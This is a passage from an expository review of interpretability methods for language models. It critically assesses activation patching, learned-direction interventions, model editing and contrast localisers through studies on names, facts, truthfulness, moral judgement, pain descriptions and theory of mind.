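The MLP direction behaves like the one in the worked example. Patching along it has a sizeable effect, while patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output also eliminates most of the effect. If the model had been using this direction, removing that part should have made little difference, as it did in the residual stream.

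The MLP patch could mislead a researcher even though it rarely flipped the answer. The original logit difference averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% reduction would lower those odds to about 6 to 1. Circuits often spread a signal over several components (four heads write this one), so a researcher could easily mistake a reduction of this size for the contribution of one important part.

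In their most telling check, Makelov and colleagues used an MLP with random weights. They trained a direction in its activations and added the resulting change in its output to the real layer's output. The effect was even larger than with the trained MLP. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the effect must depend on the layer's position between the heads that send the signal and those that read it. Makelov and colleagues expect similar directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components.

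Another possible explanation is that the MLP contains two directions that both carry the signal but cancel each other, so patching the whole layer changes nothing while patching one of them has an effect. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge they cannot rule this out for any particular layer. They consider it unlikely as a general explanation, because almost exact cancellation would have to be common and the random layer gives the same result without any training.

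They also concede that the word "illusory" depends on the choice of units. If the toy network's coordinates are rotated so that the site and the bypass mix, the illusory direction takes the role of the true carrier. Calling it illusory therefore requires treating the MLP and the residual stream as separate parts, which they defend with evidence that different kinds of component do different work. The separation is hard to avoid in any claim of localisation, since localising a function means assigning it to one component and not another.

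The pattern was stronger for facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, patching along learned directions in MLP layers could replace one landmark's city with another's. The effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

This could also explain what Hase and colleagues found. ROME changes an MLP's output weights so that the layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the layer's activation. Patching along a direction does nearly the same thing. Makelov and colleagues constructed a one-direction intervention to match each ROME edit and found that the two agreed closely in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part, the interventions stopped working almost entirely. Such an edit can therefore create a new route to the answer in a layer that never held the fact.

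This does not count against ROME as an editing method, because an edit is meant to change the model. But a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored at the edited location. The matched interventions agree on the edited fact and the overall disturbance to the layer's output, but Makelov and colleagues did not test whether those interventions also changed related facts, as a good edit should.

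### What a sound case needs

The residual stream results are an example of better evidence. Patching the whole residual stream had a large effect, and so did patching along the learned direction after removing its disconnected part. The model's natural activations along this direction also differed clearly depending on which name came first.

Makelov and colleagues then checked the direction against the known circuit. The four heads that send the signal write to it. Its cosine similarity to the direction to which the name movers' attention was most sensitive was 0.78, where 1 means identical and random directions would score about 0.03. Finding what writes to a direction and what reads from it gives evidence about the unmodified model, which a change in the output alone does not.

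They recommend searching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream. Everything that earlier layers have computed at a position must pass through it, so that position has no bypass like the one in the toy network. But a bottleneck gives a less precise location, because a successful patch there shows which information passes through, not which component computed it.

The checks also depended on earlier work by Kevin Wang and colleagues, who had identified the name mover heads. No part of the residual stream after layer 8 is disconnected from everything that follows, so Makelov and colleagues used the part read by the three main name movers as a proxy for the relevant part. A researcher studying a new behaviour would first have to find the corresponding heads.

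In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the illusion seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Testing on new prompts is therefore worthwhile but not enough, because the MLP direction worked on a template and names that were not used in the search.

In their survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) classify a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence that a feature has a role in the mechanism. For stronger evidence, they require further controls, including tests of alternative pathways. "Moderate" seems generous when researchers chose the intervention by searching for that effect, because the misleading MLP direction would count as moderate evidence.

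### Optimised edits at random heads

If a search can produce the desired effect at an unimportant site, we need to compare success at a chosen site with success elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025) made this comparison for truthfulness in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, and a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Following earlier work, they selected the 16 heads where a linear probe could best distinguish true answers from false ones.

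They began with a simple edit that added, at each selected head, the difference between its average activations on true and false answers, scaled to how much the head's activations normally vary. They scored the model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two averages. Editing the selected heads produced better scores than editing 16 random sets of the same size (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this would count as good evidence for localisation.

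Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple edit with an optimised one. They trained it to raise the probability of true answers relative to false ones, but let it write only through a chosen set of heads. The optimised edit worked about as well at the 16 selected heads as the same training did without that restriction, and it often worked just as well at random heads.

Sixteen heads might give the optimiser too much freedom, so the researchers repeated the experiment with one head at a time. Five of 24 randomly chosen heads were each enough to match the unrestricted training, and none of the five had scored well on the probe. If several unrelated heads are each sufficient, success at one of them cannot show that truthfulness is located there.

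The success of such an edit is weak evidence that truthfulness is located in the edited head. Even if a head where truthfulness really was located would always pass the test, 5 of 24 arbitrary heads (21%) also pass, so a pass favours localisation by a likelihood ratio of at most 4.8. This figure is rough because the sample is small, but at the same rate around 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would pass. For sets of 16 heads, random choices often succeed, so the ratio must be closer to 1.

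The optimised edit has one fitted part that sets its strength and another that determines what it adds. The second part is confined to the chosen heads, but the first can depend on the activations of all 32 heads in the layer, so even a "single-head" edit may use information from the other 31. The single-head result is therefore better evidence that many heads can transmit a useful change than that each head contains what is needed to compute it.

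Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits provide "little to no evidence" of localisation. Their experiment supports this for optimised edits, but it is weaker evidence about activation patching. They selected heads by probing, not patching, and the simple edits did work better on those heads. They attribute this to the probes and edits using the same activations, which may have made the edits noisy at heads with low probe accuracy. This is plausible, but the advantage is still meaningful because the simple edits depended on how each head's activations normally differ between true and false answers, which the optimised edits could ignore.

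The difference between these interventions is how much the researcher can fit to the desired result:

| Intervention | What the researcher fits to the desired output |
|---|---|
| Plain patch of a whole component | Nothing beyond the choice of site |
| Patch along a learned direction | The direction, while the two runs set the size of the change |
| Optimised edit | The direction and the size of the change |

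A plain patch inserts a complete activation from a real run. The combination with the receiving run may still be unnatural, but the patch cannot move a difference from an ignored part of a component into an inactive part, as the learned direction did. If a plain patch succeeds, the donor's activation must already contain something that affects later layers. The findings about learned directions and edits therefore do not fully apply to plain patches such as those in the rhyme experiment.

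### Arbitrary answers as a control

The search for a learned direction might create the link between input and answer by itself, as training a probe might. Arbitrary labels are therefore useful again, because a control task can use them to measure how freely a direction can be fitted.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built such a control for 29 tasks, nearly all about English grammar. In one task, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They learned a direction at many sites in the residual stream from 400 examples per task and tested it on 100 others. For the control, they replaced the two answers with "dog" and "give" but kept the grouping of the inputs. In a task on gender agreement, for example, the correct answer became "dog" wherever it had been "he" and "give" wherever it had been "she".

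Nothing in training should have taught the model to connect "he" with "dog". If a method's patch produces "dog" for the right group of inputs, the method must have created that connection. As with probes, selectivity is the result on the real task minus the result on the control. Arora and colleagues measure effects as log odds ratios, so an effect of 3 multiplies the odds of the donor's answer by about 20.

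The methods compared on Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion parameters, included DAS, the direction of a linear probe, and the difference between the two groups' average activations.

| Method | Effect on the real task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, but the probe's direction was more selective. The figures for DAS imply that, at the sites where it worked best on the real tasks, its effect with arbitrary answers averaged at least 7.4, more than two thirds of its effect on the real tasks. DAS had a larger effect than the probe but was less selective in every Pythia model from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

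The control calls into question whether the size of the effect measures how much the model relies on the direction. It does not show that the sites lack the relevant information, because a direction can produce "dog" and "give" for the right inputs only if the activation distinguishes the two groups.

DAS may find the right location even when it overstates the size of an effect. On two tasks that Arora and colleagues examined in detail, DAS gave larger effects than the probe throughout, but the two methods largely agreed on which word positions mattered most at each layer. DAS also found some effect in untrained models, so a DAS map is stronger evidence when a less flexible method agrees with it.

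This control also differs from the isomorphic kind. Its arbitrary answers test whether the method could have created the effect. A site that carries grammatical number for many purposes could easily pass, because the model has never used number to choose between "dog" and "give". Testing whether the site is dedicated to verb agreement would require another task in which the model does use number.

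### Comparing localisation methods

These studies each used their own tasks and measures, so it was hard to tell which methods locate mechanisms best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark with fixed prompt pairs and private test sets. Its two public leaderboards accept new methods, so the figures below are the original baselines and may not be the current best.

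In one part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues compare circuits found by different methods. For each method, they keep between 0.1% and all of the model's connections, patch the rest with activations from another prompt, and measure how far the behaviour departs from the full model's. A score of 0 means no departure at any circuit size. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The method with the best overall results, which estimates patching effects from gradients, scored between 0.00 and 0.22. The better methods therefore find something that random circuits lack.

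Patching each connection separately gave mixed results. On the sentences about John and Mary, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit and scored how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, with 1 as a perfect ranking. Patching scored 0.28, worse than random rankings at 0.44, while the best method scored 0.81. They used fewer examples for patching because it was slow. They also point out that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of changing many together, which is the same difficulty that redundant heads cause.

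The other part tests claims about what a site represents, using prompt pairs for which rival claims predict different answers. Suppose the receiving prompt is a multiple-choice question with options A to D, and the donor's right answer is its fourth option, labelled Z. Patching the site should make the model answer "D" if the site holds the right answer's position, and "Z" if it holds the answer's letter. In Gemma-2 2B, patching the whole residual stream at the best layer gave the predicted answer 100% of the time for the letter but 69% for the position. Patching along directions learned with DAS gave 100% for the letter and 96% for the position.

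DAS had the best results overall, but it did not always succeed. Mueller and colleagues also looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. In Gemma-2 every method performed at chance, and the best result in Llama-3.1 8B was 66%. These failures are reassuring in one respect, because they show that a learned direction cannot pass every test when the pairs are strict enough. Also, most of these searches were in the residual stream, where an unused pathway is less likely to explain a success.

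Even so, a match on the multiple-choice test identifies a variable without showing that the model has a mechanism dedicated to answering such questions. A model might use the same record of position whenever it picks an item from a list.

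## Moral sentences and matched descriptive sentences

Researchers can test whether a model's moral judgment relies on dedicated or shared mechanisms. To complete "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong", a model has to process a description of an action, evaluate it and choose a word. It might go through the same steps to judge bad manners or a badly made chair.

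Early work used controls that could not settle this. Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, wrote pairs of prompts that differ in a few words and call for opposite judgments, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". They took the difference between the two prompts' MLP activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and added a scaled version of it at the last token, rather than patching attention heads. Their controls were prompts such as "The capital of France is". A moral pair counted as a success if the preference for words like "acceptable" over words like "wrong" shifted in the expected direction and the shift was larger than 95% of those on the controls.

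At the greatest strength, 1.2, the intervention succeeded on 57 of 284 pairs (20.1%). At the other five settings it succeeded on at most 3.5%. Liga and Yu had set the threshold using strengths of up to 1.0, so it was probably somewhat too low for the result at 1.2. The controls help to rule out shifts that the intervention causes in any text. However, they can't show whether it affects moral judgment or judgment in general, because a sentence about the capital of France doesn't involve a judgment.

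### How the heads were chosen

Liga and colleagues then used pairs of the same kind to study attention heads in 14 models. These were the base and instruction-trained versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The 73 moral pairs ended in "is morally". One pair contrasted "Lying to save innocent lives" with "Lying to save your public face". The 32 control pairs described things or situations and ended in a phrase such as "is typically". One pair contrasted summer weather in Paris with winter weather there.

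For the moral pairs, the output measure was the total probability of ten approving words (acceptable, justified, right and so on) minus that of ten disapproving ones. Each control pair had its own lists, such as "warm", "hot" and "pleasant" against "cold", "cool" and "chilly". The donor was the version that should score higher. Liga and colleagues copied one head's output at a time from the donor run into the run on the other version and recorded how much the score changed. They did not divide this change by the gap between the unpatched runs.

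For each head, they averaged the absolute size of the effect over the moral pairs and subtracted the same average for the control pairs. They called the ten heads with the largest differences in each model its *located heads*, and the head with the largest difference its *top head*.

### Why a larger effect does not single out a head

Finding that a head has a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs than on the controls is weak evidence about that particular head, because nearly every head passes this test. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads pass. Across the base models, 86% to 100% of heads have a larger raw effect on the moral pairs. Averaged over all heads, the effect is 1.5 to 2.3 times as large on those pairs in six of the seven base models. In the seventh, Qwen2.5-3B, it is 16 times as large because patching hardly affects the controls.

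Dividing by the gap between the unpatched runs, as in the usual patching effect, would not have solved this, because the size of the gap doesn't predict how much patching changes the score. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average gap was 0.39 on the moral pairs and 0.25 on the controls, while the absolute effects of all heads summed to 3.5 and 1.6. In the pilot with judgments by non-moral standards, the average gap was again 0.25, but the effects summed to 3.4.

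Liga and colleagues instead divided each head's absolute effect on a pair by the sum of all heads' absolute effects on that pair. Suppose a model has 100 heads, with average absolute effects of 0.10 on the moral task and 0.05 on the control task. The totals are then 10 and 5.

| Made-up head | Moral effect | Control effect | Raw ratio | Moral share | Control share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 1% | 1% |
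| Large | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 4% | 4% |
| Selective | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 4% | 2% |

The large head's effect doubles on the moral task, but so does the average head's, and the large head's share of the total is 4% on both tasks. Only the selective head has a larger share of the moral total than of the control total. The specificity contrast would still give the large head a score of 0.15, because subtraction removes a general difference only when it adds the same amount to every head, and here it multiplies every effect. The rule that picked the located heads has the same weakness. It ranks the large head (a difference of 0.20) well above the average one (0.05), although neither has a larger effect on the moral task once the general difference is removed.

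A share is not a fraction of the model's behaviour. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effects on the moral pairs sum to about nine times the gap, so they cannot be separate contributions to it. Shares also ignore direction, so a head that pushes towards the wrong answer counts as much as one that pushes towards the right one.

### What remained after the correction

In 11 of the 14 models, the top head still had the largest difference in share of all heads, and the difference was significant. Its share on the moral pairs was 1.9 to 6.7 times its share on the controls. The table gives the moral effect divided by the control effect for the seven base models.

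| Base model | All heads, raw | Top head, raw | Top head, share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.25 | 4.64 | 2.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.60 | 5.12 | 3.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.87 | 5.50 | 3.11 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.51 | 2.98 | 1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.10 | 87.42 | 3.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.72 | 5.11 | 2.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.88 | 7.10 | 3.41 |

The exceptions were the base version of Gemma-2B, where the top head fell to seventh place, and both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, where it stayed first but the difference was not significant. The combined share of the ten located heads was 1.3 to 2.1 times as large on the moral pairs in 13 models, but only 0.7 times as large in the base version of Qwen2.5-3B. All these ratios are probably too high, because Liga and colleagues calculated them on the same pairs they had used to choose the heads.

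The larger question is what the ratios mean, because the two sets of sentences share only a general structure. Both tests compare two versions of a short sentence and measure the model's prediction of the next word. But in addition to the differences in wording and subject already described, a person would often need different steps to complete the sentences. Judging a lie requires an evaluation, while completing the sentence about Paris requires a fact about its climate. Some controls are closer to the moral sentences, such as one about the safety of a reinforced building and a condemned one.

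In 26 or 27 of the 73 moral pairs, depending on how the model splits words into tokens, the two versions had different lengths. In those pairs, the patch put activations in the wrong positions after the edited words, and it never reached the last position when the receiving prompt was the longer one.

The pilot then used a better control, comparing the moral pairs with 81 judgments by other standards. The top head of Llama-3.2-1B had a share 2.43 times as large on the moral pairs as on these judgments, where its share was almost the same as on neutral sentences. This does not establish that the head is specific to morality, because 210 of the 512 heads also had a significantly larger share on the moral pairs. The distribution of effects among heads will differ somewhat between any two sets of prompts, and this head had been chosen for its large effects on these same pairs, so it needed to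 be tested on new ones.

### Moral content, norms and the word "morally"

A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about morality, calls for a judgment of conduct, and contains the word "morally". The located heads might respond to any of these features, and each possibility predicts a different result.

| What the heads respond to | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Moral content | Their share is larger on moral judgments than on judgments by other norms |
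| Judgment by any norm | Their share is equal on both, and smaller on descriptions |
| The word "morally" | Their share drops sharply when the word is absent |

Liga and colleagues wrote new pairs to test these predictions. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, rated 242 pairs, and 227 met the criteria for inclusion:

- 80 moral pairs, such as comforting or mocking a crying child.
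- 107 pairs judged by another norm (prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence), such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party.
- 40 descriptive pairs, such as the harvest after steady rain or after severe drought.

The versions in each pair had the same number of tokens and differed in one to three of them. All pairs shared the same 28 answer words, and the moral and other normative pairs used the same four sentence templates. The models completed each sentence twice, once after "is morally" and once after just "is". Two short example sentences, one describing sunny weather as good and the other describing a flat tire as bad, preceded each sentence and made an evaluative answer more likely. Before running any model on the new pairs, Liga and colleagues decided to treat a ratio of shares as showing no meaningful specificity if its whole interval lay between 0.8 and 1.25.

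Averaged over the 14 models, the located heads' share was no larger on moral pairs than on other normative pairs. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). The heads were chosen for their effects on moral sentences, which should if anything have raised their share on moral pairs, so this result is stronger evidence than it would be for heads chosen at random. The top heads alone had an average ratio of 1.12 with "morally" (95% interval 0.98 to 1.26), far below the pilot's 2.43.

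To check whether the located heads were simply the wrong ones, Liga and colleagues chose ten heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads had 1.04 times as large a share on moral pairs as on other normative ones. Heads chosen the same way on the other normative pairs had 1.01 times as large a share on those pairs as on moral ones. The advantage on moral pairs was therefore little more than one would expect from choosing heads on any category.

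Ablation led to a similar conclusion. Replacing the located heads' outputs with their averages removed a median of 23% of the model's preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28% on other normative pairs, again with "morally". Random sets of ten heads removed about 1%. In four of the 14 models, though, at least one of 20 random sets reduced the preference on moral pairs as much as the located heads did.

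The heads' share was about a fifth larger on the non-moral normative pairs than on the descriptive ones, which at first seemed to favor judgment by norms. But every descriptive pair was about a thing, while the others were about a person's action. Liga and colleagues therefore added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is being judged, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share was the same on these pairs as on the normative ones (ratio 1.00, 95% interval 0.92 to 1.09), so the difference seems to come entirely from whether a sentence is about a person. With "morally", the share on the new pairs was halfway between the shares on the normative pairs and the pairs about things, so being about a person seems to explain about half of the difference. The new pairs' labels are less secure than the others, because language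 models checked them and the annotators did not.

The word "morally" does not explain the heads' role either. Without that word in the prompt, the heads still had four to five times the share of ten random heads on the moral and other normative pairs. They were nearly as important when the prompt ended in "is socially". Liga and colleagues conclude that the heads belong to a general circuit for evaluation.

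The last word of the prompt explains the activation of many sparse autoencoder features that had seemed moral. In Llama-3.2-1B, one set of these features had an average activation of 0.150 on the original moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. Changing the last word of the neutral prompts to "morally" raised the average to 0.096, and changing the last word of the moral prompts to "typically" lowered it to 0.007. Comparing only the original prompts would have suggested that the features represented moral content.

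The models do represent moral content somewhere. Given five examples, they completed "is a matter of" with the annotators' category for 81% to 92% of prompts. In seven of the eight models that Liga and colleagues tested, removing or exchanging a direction associated with moral words weakened moral preferences by 2% to 11%, and other preferences by less or not at all. This is some evidence that the direction contributes specifically to moral preferences, though its contribution is small compared with that of the shared heads.

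### How close the new match is

The new moral and normative pairs match each other much more closely than the original sets did. They still differ, most clearly when the sentences include "morally", because the word suits the moral pairs better. With the word, the typical difference in score between the two versions was 1.00 on moral pairs and 0.69 on the other normative pairs. Without it, the figures were 0.71 and 0.68. The comparison without "morally" is therefore better matched, and in it the located heads had a slightly smaller share on moral pairs than on the other normative pairs.

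An equal share does not prove that a head does the same computation on moral and descriptive sentences, because a patch copies the head's whole output and the share measures only how much the score changed. A linear classifier given the located heads' outputs identified which of the five standards applied to a pair 83% of the time, but it did equally well with the outputs of ten random heads. The located heads therefore carry information about the type of norm, as other heads do, but they do not affect moral judgments more than descriptive ones.

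The conclusion also depends on how the model expresses its judgment. Liga and colleagues presented the two versions as options A and B and asked the model to choose one. In this format, only six of the 14 models showed more damage on moral pairs from ablating the located heads than from ablating any of the random sets. Their result is good evidence for a shared mechanism in completing sentences with evaluative words, but weaker evidence about moral choices in other forms.

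### Pain, pleasure and a missing neutral version

Work on pain and pleasure shows how the lack of a matched task limits what researchers can conclude. Keeling and colleagues (2024) found that some language models give up points in a game when the text describes one option as painful or another as pleasant. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) looked for the activations behind such choices in one model, Gemma-2-9b-it.

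The model has to choose 1, 2 or 3 and receives that number of points. In the pain prompts, choosing 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", whose intensity is given as a rating from 1 to 10 or a description from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". In the pleasure prompts, choosing 2 also brings a pleasant feeling. The output measure is the logit for "2" minus the logit for "3".

Bianco and Shiller examined the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs in the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, mostly at the last token. Linear probes separated pain from pleasure perfectly by the second layer, which is unsurprising because the prompts contain different words.

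In the more informative tests, Bianco and Shiller changed the activations at the last token by adding or subtracting a direction calculated from the average difference between the pleasure and pain prompts. Changing the attention output of layer 14 had the largest effect, raising the logit difference by 2.00 or lowering it by 2.19 from a baseline of 1.25. Changes to the residual stream had weak effects except at very large strengths, which may push the model into states it doesn't normally enter.

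They then replaced activations at layer 14 with averages from the pain or pleasure prompts, either for the whole attention output as a single vector or for individual heads. The table shows the resulting logit differences.

| What was replaced | Pleasure prompts | Pain prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vector | 1.313 | 1.250 | 0.063 |
| Head 0 or head 1 | 1.250 | 1.250 | 0.000 |
| Head 2 or head 3 | 1.250 | 1.188 | 0.063 |
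| Heads 1 to 3 together | 1.250 | 1.250 | 0.000 |
| All 16 heads | 1.375 | 1.188 | 0.188 |

Bianco and Shiller read this as a sign that the effect is spread over several heads, but the numbers are too small to be more than weak evidence. A difference of 0.188 changes the odds between "2" and "3" by a factor of only about 1.2. Heads 2 and 3 each had an effect alone but none when replaced together with head 1. Every value in the table is a multiple of one sixteenth (0.063 when rounded), which suggests that limited numerical precision affected the results. Bianco and Shiller acknowledge that they used small sets of prompts for several of these tests and gave no uncertainty intervals.

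A more basic difficulty is that pain on option 3 and pleasure on option 2 both favour choosing 2. When the prompts gave numerical ratings, the model chose 2 in 99% of the pain trials and 98% of the pleasure trials. A patch between two such prompts has almost no difference in behaviour to transfer, even if the choice depends completely on the patched site. This may be why replacing the residual stream at layer 15 had no effect. Bianco and Shiller suggest redundancy or poorly matched donors as explanations. Prompts with verbal descriptions would have provided a larger difference to transfer, because with those the model chose 2 in the pain trials but kept choosing 3 in the pleasure trials.

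Their only control condition left out feelings altogether, and the model chose 3 in all 50 trials. This control was part of the initial behavioural test, not the patching experiments. They report no version with a neutral quantity.

Such a version might say that choosing 3 brings a momentary light with a brightness of 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. It would keep the number, the scale and the link to an option, so it could show whether a site records the strength of anything the prompt describes. But it would be a poor test of what drives the choice. The prompt would give no reason to give up a point to avoid a light, so patching between brightness levels would probably leave the answer at 3 whatever the site does.

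A better control would use a quantity that affects the choice but isn't a feeling, such as a deduction of points for choosing 3. The match would not be exact, because the model would have to subtract the points. If patching the attention output at layer 14 shifted choices about pain and choices about points equally, the site would probably handle stated penalties in general. If it shifted only the choices about pain, that would be evidence that the site does something specific to described pain, though this might be only a learned response to the word, which paraphrases could test. Neither result would show that the model feels pain, and Bianco and Shiller say the same of their own findings.

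## False beliefs and false photographs

Neuroscientists have a matched control for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what somebody else thinks. Psychologists often test this ability with a *false-belief story*. In one such story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl by the door and goes for a run. While he is out, Mia puts them in a desk drawer. Tom will look in the bowl first, because he doesn't know the keys have moved.

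The control is a *false-photograph story*, which asks what an outdated picture, map or sign shows. For example, a transit agency prints a bus schedule and later changes Route 9 to leave an hour later, but the schedule still shows the earlier time. Both this story and the one about Tom require the reader to set aside the present facts and report earlier ones, but only the story about Tom involves a mind. Both examples come from *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5 to write new stories modelled on those used in brain research.

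In the original experiments, people read stories about false beliefs and stories about false photographs in a brain scanner, and researchers looked for regions more active during the belief stories. The comparison was designed to cancel out activity due to reading, memory and keeping an outdated description apart from the present. The regions they found lie mainly where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, on both sides of the brain, and along its midline. Researchers can find them with ten stories of each kind.

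The psychologists Josef Perner and Susan Leekam have objected that a false photograph is accurate, because it shows the scene as it was when someone took the picture. Tom, by contrast, is wrong about where his keys are now. A misleading road sign would be a closer match to a false belief, because it is meant to show how things are now, as is the old bus schedule.

The stories also differ in content. Tom's story has people in it, and the question is what one of them will do, while the question in the other story is what is printed on a piece of paper. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that such differences may affect language models more than human readers. In the moral sentences, for example, the difference between people and things explained at least half of what had looked like a response to norms. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore included descriptions of people among their controls.

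### Selecting units by their activity

Researchers have used this contrast to look for units in language models that are specialised for social reasoning. Their method, called a *localiser*, differs from patching because it selects units before intervening on anything:

1. Run the model on both kinds of story and record the activity of every *unit*, meaning one number in the output of one layer. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each has 131,072 units.
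2. For each unit, subtract its average activity on the photograph stories from its average on the belief stories, and divide by the standard error of that difference.
3. Select the units with the largest values, typically the top 1%.
4. Ablate those units, usually by setting them to zero, and measure the model's accuracy on other questions.

Only the last step, ablation, tests causation. Suppose a unit has an average activity of 5 on belief stories and 1 on photograph stories because it responds to people's names, but nothing later in the model uses its output. The localiser would select this unit, although ablating it would change nothing. Suppose another unit helps to record where an object was at the start and averages 3 on both kinds of story. Ablating it could ruin the model's answers to both, but the localiser would reject it because its average activity doesn't differ between them.

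The third step also selects 1% of the units whether or not the model has any specialised ones. If no unit distinguished the stories, about 5% would still show a significant difference between them by chance, at the usual significance level. In the example above, that is more than 6,500 units, five times as many as the localiser selects.

Even the ablation needs a comparison, because zero may be far from a unit's normal value, and setting many units to zero can damage a model whatever those units do. The three studies below compared the selected units with others but chose the comparison units differently.

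### Three studies of social reasoning

The first study, *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), covered 18 models and began with language. The researchers selected units by comparing activity on sentences with activity on strings of meaningless words. In all ten models they tested by ablation, the selected units were important for language. Ablating 0.125% of all units, selected this way, caused a large drop on language tests (an effect size of 0.8), while ablating the same number of random units had little effect (0.1).

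AlKhamissi and colleagues studied social reasoning in ten instruction-trained models with up to 13 billion parameters. They selected units using ten belief stories and ten photograph stories, then tested the models on ToMi, a set of 620 short stories in which someone moves an object. They found specialised units in only four of the models. Ablating the selected 1% of units hurt answers about false beliefs more than ablating random units did in Mistral-7B-Instruct, but not in Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct.

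They compared the selected units with only three random sets in each model. If the selected units were no different from a fourth random set, they would do the most damage by chance in about a quarter of the models, or two or three out of ten. Four positive models are therefore weak evidence unless the selected units did much more damage than the random sets in those models.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the test with more comparisons. They ran all the social tests on 11 language models and gave mathematical questions to five vision-language models. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. They again used ten stories of each kind, and compared the most active 1% of units with the least active 1% and with 15 random selections.

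Ablating the most active units did not reduce accuracy significantly more than the other ablations on any of three social benchmarks. Jamaa and colleagues also selected units that were more active on hard arithmetic than on easy arithmetic. Ablating these units lowered accuracy on all three social benchmarks more than ablating the units selected with the belief stories did. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, the least active units mattered more than either the most active or the random ones. The localiser thus failed to find units especially important for either ability.

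Tsvilodub and colleagues asked instead whether social reasoning shares units with *pragmatic language*, which means understanding what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. They tested 20 models and wrote 100 stories for each condition. They used several contrasts in addition to beliefs and photographs. In one, the target and control used the same story about a player rejecting an offer of money, but the target question was what the player believed and the control question was how much money the player would have. This control matches its target more closely than a photograph story does, because only the question and its possible answers change.

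They ablated up to 1% of units and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of units whose activity hardly differed between conditions. The table gives the average effects on the scale of their regression model, with 95% intervals.

| Tasks | Harm from the selected units | Extra harm compared with control units |
|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
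| Pragmatic language | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |

If these figures are changes in log odds, as is usual in this kind of regression, a model that was right 70% of the time on social reasoning would fall to about 64.5% after the researchers ablated the selected units and to about 65.9% after they ablated the control units. Most of the harm would therefore come from ablating units of any kind, and the selected units would add only about 1.4 percentage points. This extra harm appeared only when the researchers selected units using beliefs and photographs or the stories about money.

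Tsvilodub and colleagues interpret their results as suggestive evidence that the two abilities share units. This interpretation seems right, but the results don't show that the units are specifically social. They found no clear harm to general language ability, but couldn't show that pragmatic language was harmed more. More importantly, in the models they examined further, ablating the selected units had a similar effect on *entity tracking*, which means following the changing states of things described in a text and doesn't require considering what anyone thinks.

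Behavioural evidence also suggests that much of the difficulty in social benchmarks comes from tracking the facts. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models given a reliable record of the state of the world have much less trouble with beliefs than their overall scores had suggested. An ablation could therefore lower a model's score on social reasoning just by making it lose track of an object.

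### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways that could affect the results.

| | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models given social tests | 10 | 11 | 20 |
| Stories in each condition | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Comparison units | 3 random sets | Least active units and 15 random sets | Units with the smallest differences in activity |
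| How models answered | Most probable option | Generated text | Most probable option |
| Extra harm from selected units | In 4 models | None detected | Small average effect |

The findings conflict less than they seem to. An average effect of one or two percentage points would be hard to detect with 11 models and three benchmarks. The choice of models may also matter. Jamaa and colleagues left out Mistral-7B-Instruct, for which the earlier study had reported specialised units, and included Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct, for which it had not.

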